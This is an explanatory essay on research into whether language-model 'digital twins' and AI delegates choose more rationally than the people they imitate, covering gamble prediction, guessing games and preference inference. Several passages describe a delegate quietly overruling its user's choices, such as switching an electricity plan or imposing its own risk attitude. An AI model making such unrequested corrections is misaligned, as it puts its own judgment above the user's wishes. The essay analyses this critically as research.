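# Language-model simulations of people that are more rational than the people

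## What does it mean for a simulated person to be more rational than the real one?

A large language model can imitate a particular person when a researcher or company gives it that person's survey answers, interviews or writing and asks it to answer or choose as the person would. The result is usually called a digital twin. Companies sell twins as stand-ins for survey respondents, and some have begun to use similar systems as delegates, which make choices on a person's behalf that affect that person. In many experiments the twin chooses more rationally, by some standard, than the person does. In others it reproduces familiar human biases or exaggerates them.

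An experiment on electricity plans is a simple case of the twin doing "better". Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked 600 Americans to choose between a cheaper supplier and a greener one. The researchers told some of them, picked at random, that they already had the cheaper plan, and told the rest that they already had the green one. Anybody could switch. People who started on the green plan stayed on it considerably more often than people who started on the cheap plan moved to it, a pattern that psychologists call a default effect. Then 600 digital twins, one for each participant, answered the same question, and the starting plan made no statistically significant difference to their choices. (On a famous question about organ donation the same twins did show a strong default effect, and the people showed none.)

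The starting plan changes neither the price nor the source of the electricity, so someone who knows what they want should choose the same plan whichever one they start on. By that standard the twins chose better. But if someone who would have stayed on the green plan had their twin handling the household bills, the twin might have moved them to the cheaper supplier, and it's not obvious that they would have welcomed the change. This would be an unrequested correction, where a delegate chooses more rationally than its user would, although neither the user nor the developer asked for that.

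### Predicting people, answering as a person, choosing for a person

Whether extra rationality is a fault depends on the task. It is a fault when the task is to predict what people choose, because the prediction is right only if it matches what they did. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, set several language models this task. They described pairs of gambles and asked which one a participant in an experiment would pick. They also asked what share of participants would pick each gamble.

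A model can also answer as a person. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same gambles and asked what "you" would choose, so that the model played the participant. The twins in the electricity study did this too, each playing a particular individual. The target is still the person's own answer, but the instruction is more ambiguous, because "what would you choose?" could equally be a request for the model's best judgement.

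When a simulation chooses for a person, its choices can affect what the person receives. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied 267 people who each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, made choices in 13 new problems, once using the person's past choices and once using the written instructions. A participant's bonus could come from a lottery that Claude had picked. Ellis and Huang score the agent by its match rate, the share of the person's actual choices that the agent also makes.

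A user may not want a delegate that always chooses as they would. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent minimised only the price, but the traveller also cares about travel time. But a user who always falls for overpriced insurance might be delighted with a delegate that turns it down. So a gap between the delegate's choice and the user's can be a service or an intrusion, and the match rate alone doesn't show which.

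A twin is built from whatever record of the person its builder can get. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to classic biases, which took each person about two and a half hours. Each twin in the electricity study is an off-the-shelf model with one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt. The start-up Simile sells twins for market research, and Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Other products speak or act for their owners. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, lets his more than 1,000 employees talk to a double that he built with Claude from his interviews, public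 writing and internal messages, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Twin1 AI offers companies a twin of each professional that can take permitted actions and logs them, as ByteMaster (2026) reports in *Цифровой двойник каждого сотрудника*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's staff, Claude interviewed 69 employees about their wishes, then bought, sold and negotiated for them with $100 each, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. Ordinary AI agents that are not twins also send emails, edit calendars and place orders for their users (*DelegationBench*, 2026).

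### Four meanings of "more rational"

Research on these systems uses "more rational" to describe at least four different findings, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

"More rational" often means that the simulated person's choices follow expected value more closely than the real person's do. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Liu and colleagues treat the gamble with the highest expected value as the rational choice. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), its predictions of human choices had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48.

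Being more rational can also mean being more consistent. The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer to the same question. Liu and colleagues repeated a random 1,000 of their problems with chain of thought and got identical answers every time, even with the model's randomness setting well above zero. Economists usually mean something stricter, which is that one fixed set of preferences could have produced all of a person's answers to different questions.

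A simulated person may also be better informed than the real one. Peng and colleagues asked 400 people and their simulated twins to pick the right definition of charges such as a hotel's "resort fee" or a car rental firm's "concession recovery fee" from four options. The people got 51.75% right and the twins 99.88%. This kind of ignorance isn't irrational in any deep sense, because somebody who has never heard of a concession recovery fee can still choose sensibly given what they know. But a twin that knows what the fee is will make different choices from a person who doesn't, and an observer who sees only the choices may attribute the difference to reasoning.

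Finally, some results concern strategy, which means taking into account how others will respond later when deciding how to act now. In another part of the same project, the twins were more likely than the people to choose online content to influence what a platform would recommend next.

A person can easily have one of these qualities without another. Someone who turns down every gamble is perfectly consistent but often falls far short of maximising expected value. An expert on hotel fees can still stick with whatever plan was preselected. A report that a model is "more rational than people" is therefore not very informative without a named measure.

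### One refusal that theory allows and one pair of choices that it forbids

Normative theories of choice are about how people should choose, given what they want, while descriptive theories are about how people actually choose. Liu and colleagues note that early economists built models and policies on the assumption that people are rational. In doing so, those economists used a normative theory as a descriptive one. Psychologists then documented systematic departures from rationality. For example, people tend to gamble on small chances of a gain but avoid gambling when the chance is moderate or large, and they tend to do the reverse with losses. A twin meant to answer as its user would is descriptive, so it should reproduce those departures in a user who has them.

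Normative accounts also disagree with each other. Suppose someone can have $45 for sure or a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so a person who takes the $45 fails to maximise expected value. Most people would hesitate to call that a mistake, and the standard theory in economics agrees with them. Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over how much the person values each outcome instead of over dollars. Suppose this person values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before:

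- $45 for sure: √45 ≈ 6.71
- 50% chance of $100: 0.5 × √100 = 5

This person clearly prefers the sure $45. They would swap the gamble for any sure amount above $25, since √25 equals the gamble's expected utility of 5. They are averse to risk, and their preferences are entirely coherent. A delegate that took the gamble for them would gain $5 on average, but it would go against what they want by replacing their attitude to risk with its own. A study that scores rationality by expected value would record this as an improvement.

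Expected utility is permissive, then, but it does forbid some things. Consider two choices:

- $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000

Plenty of people take the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. Both reactions feel natural. Giving up certainty seems a high price for another $1,000, whereas 25% and 20% are both long shots, so one may as well go for the bigger prize. Yet no utility function allows the combination. Write u for the person's utility and set the utility of winning nothing at zero, which is harmless because the scale has no natural zero. The two choices then require:

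- First choice: u($3,000) > 0.80 × u($4,000)
- Second choice: 0.20 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000), or, multiplying by four, 0.80 × u($4,000) > u($3,000)

The second line contradicts the first, whatever u is. The second choice is the same as the first, except that three-quarters of the time the person gets nothing, whichever option they picked. The rest of the time, they face $3,000 for sure against an 80% chance of $4,000. According to expected utility theory, this added chance of getting nothing shouldn't change which option they prefer.

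Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, because the second choice multiplies both chances of winning by the same ratio. It is one of several "Allais-type" patterns, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, who published on them in 1953. Ellis and Huang designed some of their lottery problems to detect these patterns, including one with the same probabilities as this example. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose, accounts for the effect by assuming that they weight probabilities unevenly, so a drop from certainty to 80% affects their choice more than its size alone would suggest. Theorists still disagree about whether such choices are mistakes.

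In this example, unlike the $45 refusal, a delegate could become more coherent than the user by overruling either of the user's choices, and consistency alone does not favour one over the other. A delegate that maximises expected value takes the chance of $4,000 both times, since $3,200 beats $3,000 and $800 beats $750. It gives up the user's certain $3,000 and accepts a one-in-five risk of nothing. A delegate with square-root utility takes the $3,000 option both times, so it keeps the user's certain $3,000 but overrules the user's choice between the two long shots.

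### Bias and noise

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rationality. Noise is unsystematic variation in a person's choices when they answer the same question more than once. Toubia and colleagues asked people 88 of their questions again at least two weeks later. They scored yes-or-no answers by whether the two matched and numerical answers by how close they were, and the average score was 81.72%. Because people's own answers vary this much, we should not expect a digital twin to predict them perfectly.

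Random errors in people's choices can look like bias. Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show a common ratio effect or a closely related effect, in either direction. Three quarters of them showed at least one, and 23% showed three or four. Some of those reversals are probably mistakes. In the example above, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so an error in judgement too small to change the first choice may be enough to change the second. A person who really prefers the $3,000 option both times would then sometimes appear to show the common ratio effect.

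Removing noise can also be mistaken for removing bias. Suppose a woman repeatedly faces the same pair of gambles and takes the one with the higher expected value 70% of the time. A simulated twin that always gives her usual answer takes it every time. The twin looks much more rational than she is on a measure of expected value, although it has the same leanings and is only more consistent. It will also match her next choice 70% of the time, whereas a more faithful twin that varied as she does would match it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a developer who tunes a delegate for its match rate has a reason to make it more consistent than its user, even without deciding that the user's choices need correcting.

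## Do language models expect people to choose more rationally than they do?

When the choices are between gambles, language models mostly expect people to choose more rationally than people actually do, as long as the model reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues took their gambles from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. At least 15 people faced each problem and answered it five times, and the dataset gives the share of answers choosing each gamble. Liu and colleagues kept the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and got feedback.

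They tested five models from 2024. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions of individual choices and the expected-value rule.

| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | 0.48 |

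The errors that Liu and colleagues report alongside these numbers imply that GPT-4o, with chain of thought, predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. The majority of participants picked that gamble in only about 74%. In the remaining problems, roughly a quarter of the total, most people chose the other gamble, and GPT-4o predicted the wrong choice in the great majority of these.

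Without chain of thought, the models followed expected value less closely than people do, and they departed from it in a different way. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighted probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance and a 99% chance as the same. When the same theory is fitted to people, it gives a mixture in which they sometimes distort probabilities but don't ignore them.

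Telling GPT-4o the age and sex of the person choosing made almost no difference to its predictions, but telling it that the chooser was a monkey changed them. Its predictions for monkeys followed expected value a little less closely than its predictions for men and women, and correlated better with what people had chosen (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55).

### A better correlation with a worse error

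Chain of thought slightly raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64. But it worsened the model's mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual shares, from 0.137 to 0.160.

Both can happen because correlation measures whether predictions go up and down with the truth, while squared error measures how far away they are. Imagine two forecasters who predict what percentage of people will choose the first gamble in four problems:

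| People who chose it | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0% |

The bold forecaster always picks the more popular gamble, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual shares of people choosing each gamble, compared with 0.32 for the cautious forecaster. But its squared error is five times as large (0.125 compared with 0.025) because people were never unanimous. GPT-4 Turbo predicted like the bold forecaster when it reasoned, because it then gave a single yes-or-no answer to each problem.

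The models' extreme predictions greatly increased their error. The published correlations and errors together imply that the share of people choosing a given gamble had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across problems. Answering "50%" to every problem would therefore have produced a squared error of about 0.05, while no model got below 0.09 in any of the three tasks.

This format can't explain most of the gap in the main result, although a model that always gives the likeliest answer does remove the noise from human behaviour. The figure of 0.48 for people is consistent with a comparison that already uses the majority's choice in each problem, so a model that guessed the majority perfectly would also score 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with the expected-value rule.

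### Problems with the prompt and the benchmark

The wording of the prompt is a more serious difficulty. It describes a person who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally should calculate expected values, whatever it would otherwise have predicted about people. The 0.94 may therefore partly reflect how closely the model followed the prompt.

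The prompt also includes the rule that participants get 10% of their reward as a bonus, or no bonus if the reward is negative. This makes expected value a poor guide even for someone who cares only about money. Suppose the options are $20 for sure and a coin toss between winning $100 and losing $100. The toss has an expected value of zero, so the $20 is the rational choice under the benchmark. But the $20 pays a bonus of $2, while the toss pays $10 half the time and otherwise nothing, which is $5 on average. A participant who noticed this would take the toss, which is irrational under the benchmark.

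The benchmark also counts ordinary, coherent risk aversion as irrational, so the 0.48 understates how sensible people's choices were. But GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.61 with those choices, and that figure doesn't depend on how rationality is defined. The choices in this dataset were predictable, since Peterson and colleagues had already captured them with fairly simple machine-learning models.

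The paper is also inconsistent about how closely GPT-4o with chain of thought correlates with expected value. The main results give a correlation of 0.94, but an appendix on the models' randomness setting gives about 0.54. The appendix figures are nearly the same as those for GPT-4o's correlation with people's choices, so a copying error seems likely.

People may make the same mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people predict others will be closer to risk-neutral than they are. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the choices in choices13k, so we don't know whether GPT-4o predicts them worse than an ordinary person would.

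### Guessing what other people will guess

In a game, unlike a gamble, a player's best move depends on what the others will do, so the move can reveal what the player expects of them. Economists often use a guessing game called a beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest.

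If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all reason this way and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all pick 22, it is 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their number while the others keep theirs. Real people stop much earlier. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students averaged 36.7.

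In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the guessing game from earlier experiments, 50 times each. In Nagel's version, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, all well below the students' average. HSE University's article about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

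That goes beyond the study, which gives no win rates. A guess below the students' average may be exactly right, because the winning number is also below that average. The students' average guess was 36.7, and two-thirds of that is 24.5, so GPT-4o's average guess of 22.0 was much closer to the winning number. A fairer test is to calculate the average a model would have to expect for its guess to be the best one, by dividing the guess by two-thirds, or by one-half in the version where the target is half the average. This ignores the small effect of the model's own number.

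| | Guess, two-thirds game | Average it implies | Guess, half game | Average it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.0 | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Students' actual average | | 36.7 | | 27.1 |

By this measure, "AI overestimates how smart people are" is a fair description of only some of these models. Llama 4 Maverick greatly overestimated the students' sophistication, and Gemini overestimated it in both games. Claude overestimated it in the first game and was nearly right in the second. The two GPT models were fairly close in the first game and underestimated it in the second.

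The prompt also makes the results harder to interpret, because it described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. If this was an instruction to answer as a student would, the right answer was 36.7 and all five models guessed too low, but if it was an instruction to win, the right answer was 24.5. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-4o.

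The models did respond to who their opponents were. Claude's average guess in one two-thirds game was 27.9 against people who score low on a test of reflective thinking and 8.5 against people who score high. But none of the models' explanations mentioned that 0 can never lose in the two-player version, where two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. In an earlier experiment, 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0 in that game.

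Studies differ on whether models reason further ahead than people in this game. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, simulated players thought zero to one steps ahead, fewer than people did in earlier experiments. Model size may explain some of the difference between studies. When Alekseenko and colleagues ran Llama models of different sizes on Nagel's two-thirds game, the average guess was 42.5 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 17.7 for the one with 405 billion.

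*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 newer models play the two-thirds game against recorded human players, with the aim of winning. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, won 17% of its sessions, the highest rate of any model, while the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8% and 10%. How good these rates are depends on the size of the groups, since a random player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time, but the models can still be compared with each other. The two reasoning models did better on questions from the International Economics Olympiad, getting about 95% correct compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. These results are consistent with the reasoning models expecting people to reason more than they do, although win rates alone don't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

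Huang and colleagues also measured how varied the models' predictions were across nine tasks, including games and personality surveys. Predictions from the leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's real answers. Predictions from Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, had 93%. So the newer models still predict that people are more alike than they are, which is a different error from predicting that they are too rational.

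### More rational, or just fairer?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collects 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games and proposes a single explanation for them. Teo describes human play as the textbook solution plus a correction that comes from people's limited ability to compute, and suggests that models retrieve the solution without the correction because they were trained on the textbooks.

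This fits the guessing games quite well. It also fits a study in the collection on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In theory the second player should accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers below about 30%. In that study, models that were better at reasoning came closer to the theory and were less like real people.

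But in other results from the same collection, GPT-3.5 was further from the textbook solution than people were. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to betray the other player, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people cooperated 37% of the time. It also gave away more than people do in the dictator game, where the textbook answer for a selfish player is to give nothing. If models simply retrieved the textbook solution, they would be less generous than people in these games. Teo offers no new data, and the theory would need an addition to explain these results. Perhaps post-training has taught the models to be agreeable.

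### Simulated managers

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms run their stock, queues and supply chains. Other teams had recently repeated these experiments with people. The models ran without reasoning modes switched on and were told to maximise profit. They were often biased in the same direction as people. For instance, people tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nine of the 11 models did both.

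When a single person makes the decisions, Zhang and colleagues find that the models are on average closer to the optimum than people are. One of the forecasting experiments shows how misleading that average can be. Participants predicted the next period's demand from past figures, and the researchers measured how strongly they reacted to their latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

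A forecaster with α = 0 ignores the latest figure, and one with α = 1 uses it as the new forecast. The best α is 0 when demand only fluctuates around a fixed level, but 0.94 in this experiment when the level itself keeps moving.

| | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |

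Suppose the old forecast was 100 and demand turned out to be 120. In the unstable setting, the best new forecast is about 119; people would forecast 118 and GPT-4 would forecast 107. In the stable setting, the best forecast is still 100; people would forecast 112 and GPT-4 would forecast 103. GPT-4 reacts less to news than people do in both settings, which makes it look more rational than people in the stable setting and much less rational in the unstable one. Someone who tested only the stable setting would conclude that GPT-4 is hyper-rational.

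The models had more trouble drawing conclusions from other people's behaviour. In one experiment, customers decide whether to buy a product after seeing how long the wait is. If some earlier customers knew the product's quality, a long wait suggests that it is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. When informed customers might be in the queue, DeepSeek-V3's purchases at a three-week wait rose from 1% to 89%, and GPT-4's purchases at a one-week wait fell from 100% to 12%. None of the 11 models reproduced both effects.

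In all these studies, it is hard to separate what a model expects people to do from what it would do itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 360 people three laboratory tasks, and asked the models to play without imitating anyone. Most models beat the people, but they played differently. In a betting task, people bet little when the odds were close to even and much more when the odds were good, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. A model that plays this way as itself may well do the same when asked to simulate a person. In the gambling study, GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as the correlation for its predictions of other people's choices.

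### Working backwards from choices to preferences

An assistant often also needs to infer what people want from what they chose. Liu and colleagues tested language models on this with a 2017 experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues ran on people. If someone picks a bag with one black candy over a bag with a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one, that is strong evidence that they like black candy, but it would be no evidence if the first bag were the only option. Jern's participants ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular candy. Another group did the same for choices between electric shocks, but there, taking one shock instead of two is little evidence of which shock the person minds least.

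The models couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had them compare all 1,081 pairs. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking for the candies had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a theory that assumes the chooser is rational apart from some noise. For the shocks, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with any rational theory.

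So GPT-4o interprets choices much as people do, as if the chooser were rational. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why language models can seem so human while predicting human choices badly. A user may also not notice when a model acting for them misreads them, because a friend would probably have made the same mistake.

### Cooking or takeaway

Suppose a man plans every morning to cook dinner but orders takeaway four evenings in five. A delegate now handles his dinners and must work out from his record what he wants.

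The noisy-rational theory gives it a rule for doing so. People choose an option more often the more they value it, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options, this means that

ln(share of takeaway ÷ share of cooking) = u(takeaway) − u(cooking)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side, known as the log-odds, is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A delegate that assumes rationality concludes that he prefers takeaway by 1.39 units. It might then order takeaway all five evenings, since that is the option with the higher utility, and he would cook even less than he did before.

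Now suppose that he is tired in the evening and the app is on his phone, and that this adds 2 units to the pull of takeaway without making him value it any more. Then

1.39 = u(takeaway) + 2 − u(cooking)

so u(takeaway) − u(cooking) = −0.61. He prefers cooking. Without the temptation he would order takeaway on about 35% of evenings, and a delegate that understood this would buy vegetables.

Both explanations predict takeaway on 80% of evenings, so watching him for another year won't show which is right. The temptation of 2 units is also arbitrary. With 1.39 he would be indifferent between takeaway and cooking, and with 5 he would greatly prefer to cook.

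Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

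Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, they find that these are among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
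- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite.
- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The sensible explanation, that the man wants to cook but gives in when he's tired, is longer because it has to describe both his wants and his weakness. This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof because it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language to measure length in, and they describe the resulting claims as semi-formal.

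They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which cannot be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. People evidently make such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. A delegate could assume, for example, that a plan the man makes in the morning better reflects what he wants than an order he places at eight in the evening. It could also ask him, but his answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret (perhaps he says that he wants to cook because it sounds better). Taking him at his word is itself an assumption, though usually a good one.

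The noisy-rational theory allows only for occasional mistakes. If the man ordered takeaway one evening in five, the delegate would treat it as a slip and infer that he prefers cooking. When he orders it four evenings in five, the delegate mistakes the slips for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead any observer who assumes that people are rational apart from noise.

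With the gambles, the prompt stated the goal, so a model that assumed people were rational replaced their actual choices with rational ones. Here the delegate has to infer the person's goal from his choices, so the same assumption leads it to treat his bad habit as something he wants and make it permanent.

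## Are digital twins of particular people more rational than those people?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had little or no information about the person whose choices it was predicting. A digital twin has much more. If its prompt includes someone's wrong answers on a numeracy test, the model has direct evidence that this person makes mistakes with numbers, so one might expect it to stop predicting textbook choices for them.

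Research mostly hasn't shown that digital twins are more rational than the people they imitate. The twins know more, and on several tests they choose more sensibly. But they also reproduce some well-known biases, and a few of the published examples of "hyper-rational" twins are weaker than they look.

### About half of the classic biases

Toubia and colleagues included 16 classic experiments on bias in Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind the electricity twins. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first of its four surveys, 2,058 completed all four, doing the bias experiments twice. Toubia and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to build a twin of each person from that person's other answers, and had the twin do the same experiments.

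The people showed 15 of the 16 expected effects, and the twins fully reproduced eight of those. For example, both were more willing to drive to another shop to save money on a cheap calculator than to save the same amount on an expensive jacket.

Some of the other results make the twins look more rational than the people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly guess a random outcome. Suppose a card is red 75% of the time. Someone who always guesses red is right 75% of the time, but someone who guesses red three times in four is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Many people vary their guesses to match the odds. All of the twins chose the best strategy, but only about 30% of the people did. Another question offers a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

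Another possible explanation for the vaccine result is that the twins trust doctors more than people do. In a third experiment, people thought better of a doctor's decision to operate when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was riskier. The twins approved of the decision either way. Toubia and colleagues suggest checking whether twins generally view the medical profession more favourably than people do.

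On the Allais problem, the twins were more consistent than the people but not closer to maximising expected value. Every twin chose the safer lottery in both versions, while the people were divided and their choices shifted between versions. In the classic form, the riskier lottery has the higher expected value, so Liu and colleagues would have scored the twins as less rational than the people.

Better reasoning alone doesn't explain two further results. The twins showed anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, when they estimated the height of the tallest redwood. They didn't show it when estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. The twins also reversed the sunk cost effect, in which people use something more because they have already paid for it. A rational chooser would ignore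 the earlier payment, so the reversed effect is also irrational.

Across these experiments and a survey on product prices, the twins' answers scored 71.72% for closeness to the person's original answers. Random guesses scored 59.17%, and people's own repeated answers scored 81.72%, so the twins' score was a little over halfway between the two. Having the model reason before answering lowered the score slightly, to 70.39%. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Database Report*, the journal version of the paper, that these results be treated as a lower bound, since other researchers might find better ways to build twins.

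### More data but hardly more accuracy

All 16 of those experiments come from published research, so the model had probably been trained on accounts of many of them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a larger project that included the electricity experiment, used more new material. The researchers ran 19 studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and gave the same questions to their twins. They registered their comparisons in advance and measured 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from misinformation to luxury sweaters. *Science Advances* published the work, and 1,784 people took part, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* on the news site Scimex.

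These twins ran on the larger GPT-4.1. Besides everything else, their prompts included the person's answers to the bias experiments, which gave evidence of that person's mistakes. The prompts also told the model to answer as the person would, "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

Peng and colleagues score each answer by how far the twin missed, relative to the length of the scale:

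accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

If someone answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 5, the accuracy is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The table gives the average accuracy for twins with different amounts of personal data. The last column converts this accuracy into the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's on a 1-to-7 scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average miss |
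|---|---|---|
| Full record (500 questions) | 0.748 | 1.5 points |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.6 points |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.2 points |

The full record made almost no difference. Even 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who avoids extreme answers scores high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75.

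The personal data was more useful for telling people apart. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers for each outcome. The average was only 0.20, but the full record did better than demographic facts alone. In one study, where people rated how little control they felt over their lives, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Twins' answers can apparently reflect that one person feels less in control than another without matching what either person would say.

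Part of the problem may be the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records, together with up to 650 participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The average correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Five hundred survey answers may not contain much information about how someone will answer an unrelated question. When they don't, a twin has to fall back on the answer the underlying model would have given without them.

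### What twins know and what they say they do

The clearest evidence that twins are too rational is that they almost never missed the definition of a hotel or car rental fee, while the people were right about half of the time. Yet both groups gave the fees nearly the same average fairness rating (3.27 for twins and 3.28 for people, out of 7). The survey showed people the correct definition before they rated the fee, so we don't know whether the twins would have matched people who hadn't seen it.

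The sweater study also suggests that the twins are more rational than the people, although Peng and colleagues don't use it as evidence for this. The geometric mean of people's guesses at the price of a luxury sweater was about $150, while the twins' was about $340. The real sweaters on which the descriptions were based cost $532 on average.

Another study was about "quantitative intuition", the skill of combining data with judgement. It gave 1,323 people partial information about a problem and asked whether they would make a rough estimate. It also gave them data on a struggling company and asked them to describe its situation, which they could do by summarising the figures or by combining them into an explanation. A further study asked users of TikTok and Netflix how the apps choose what to recommend and whether they ever try to influence the recommendations.

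| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Would make a rough estimate | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| Drew the company's data together | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Knew that TikTok uses past behaviour | 90.2% | 99.6% |
| Knew that Netflix uses past behaviour | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| Rate videos to steer TikTok | 53.0% | 78.2% |
| Rate titles to steer Netflix | 54.3% | 99.5% |
| Avoid unwanted content strategically on TikTok | 50.9% | 95.7% |
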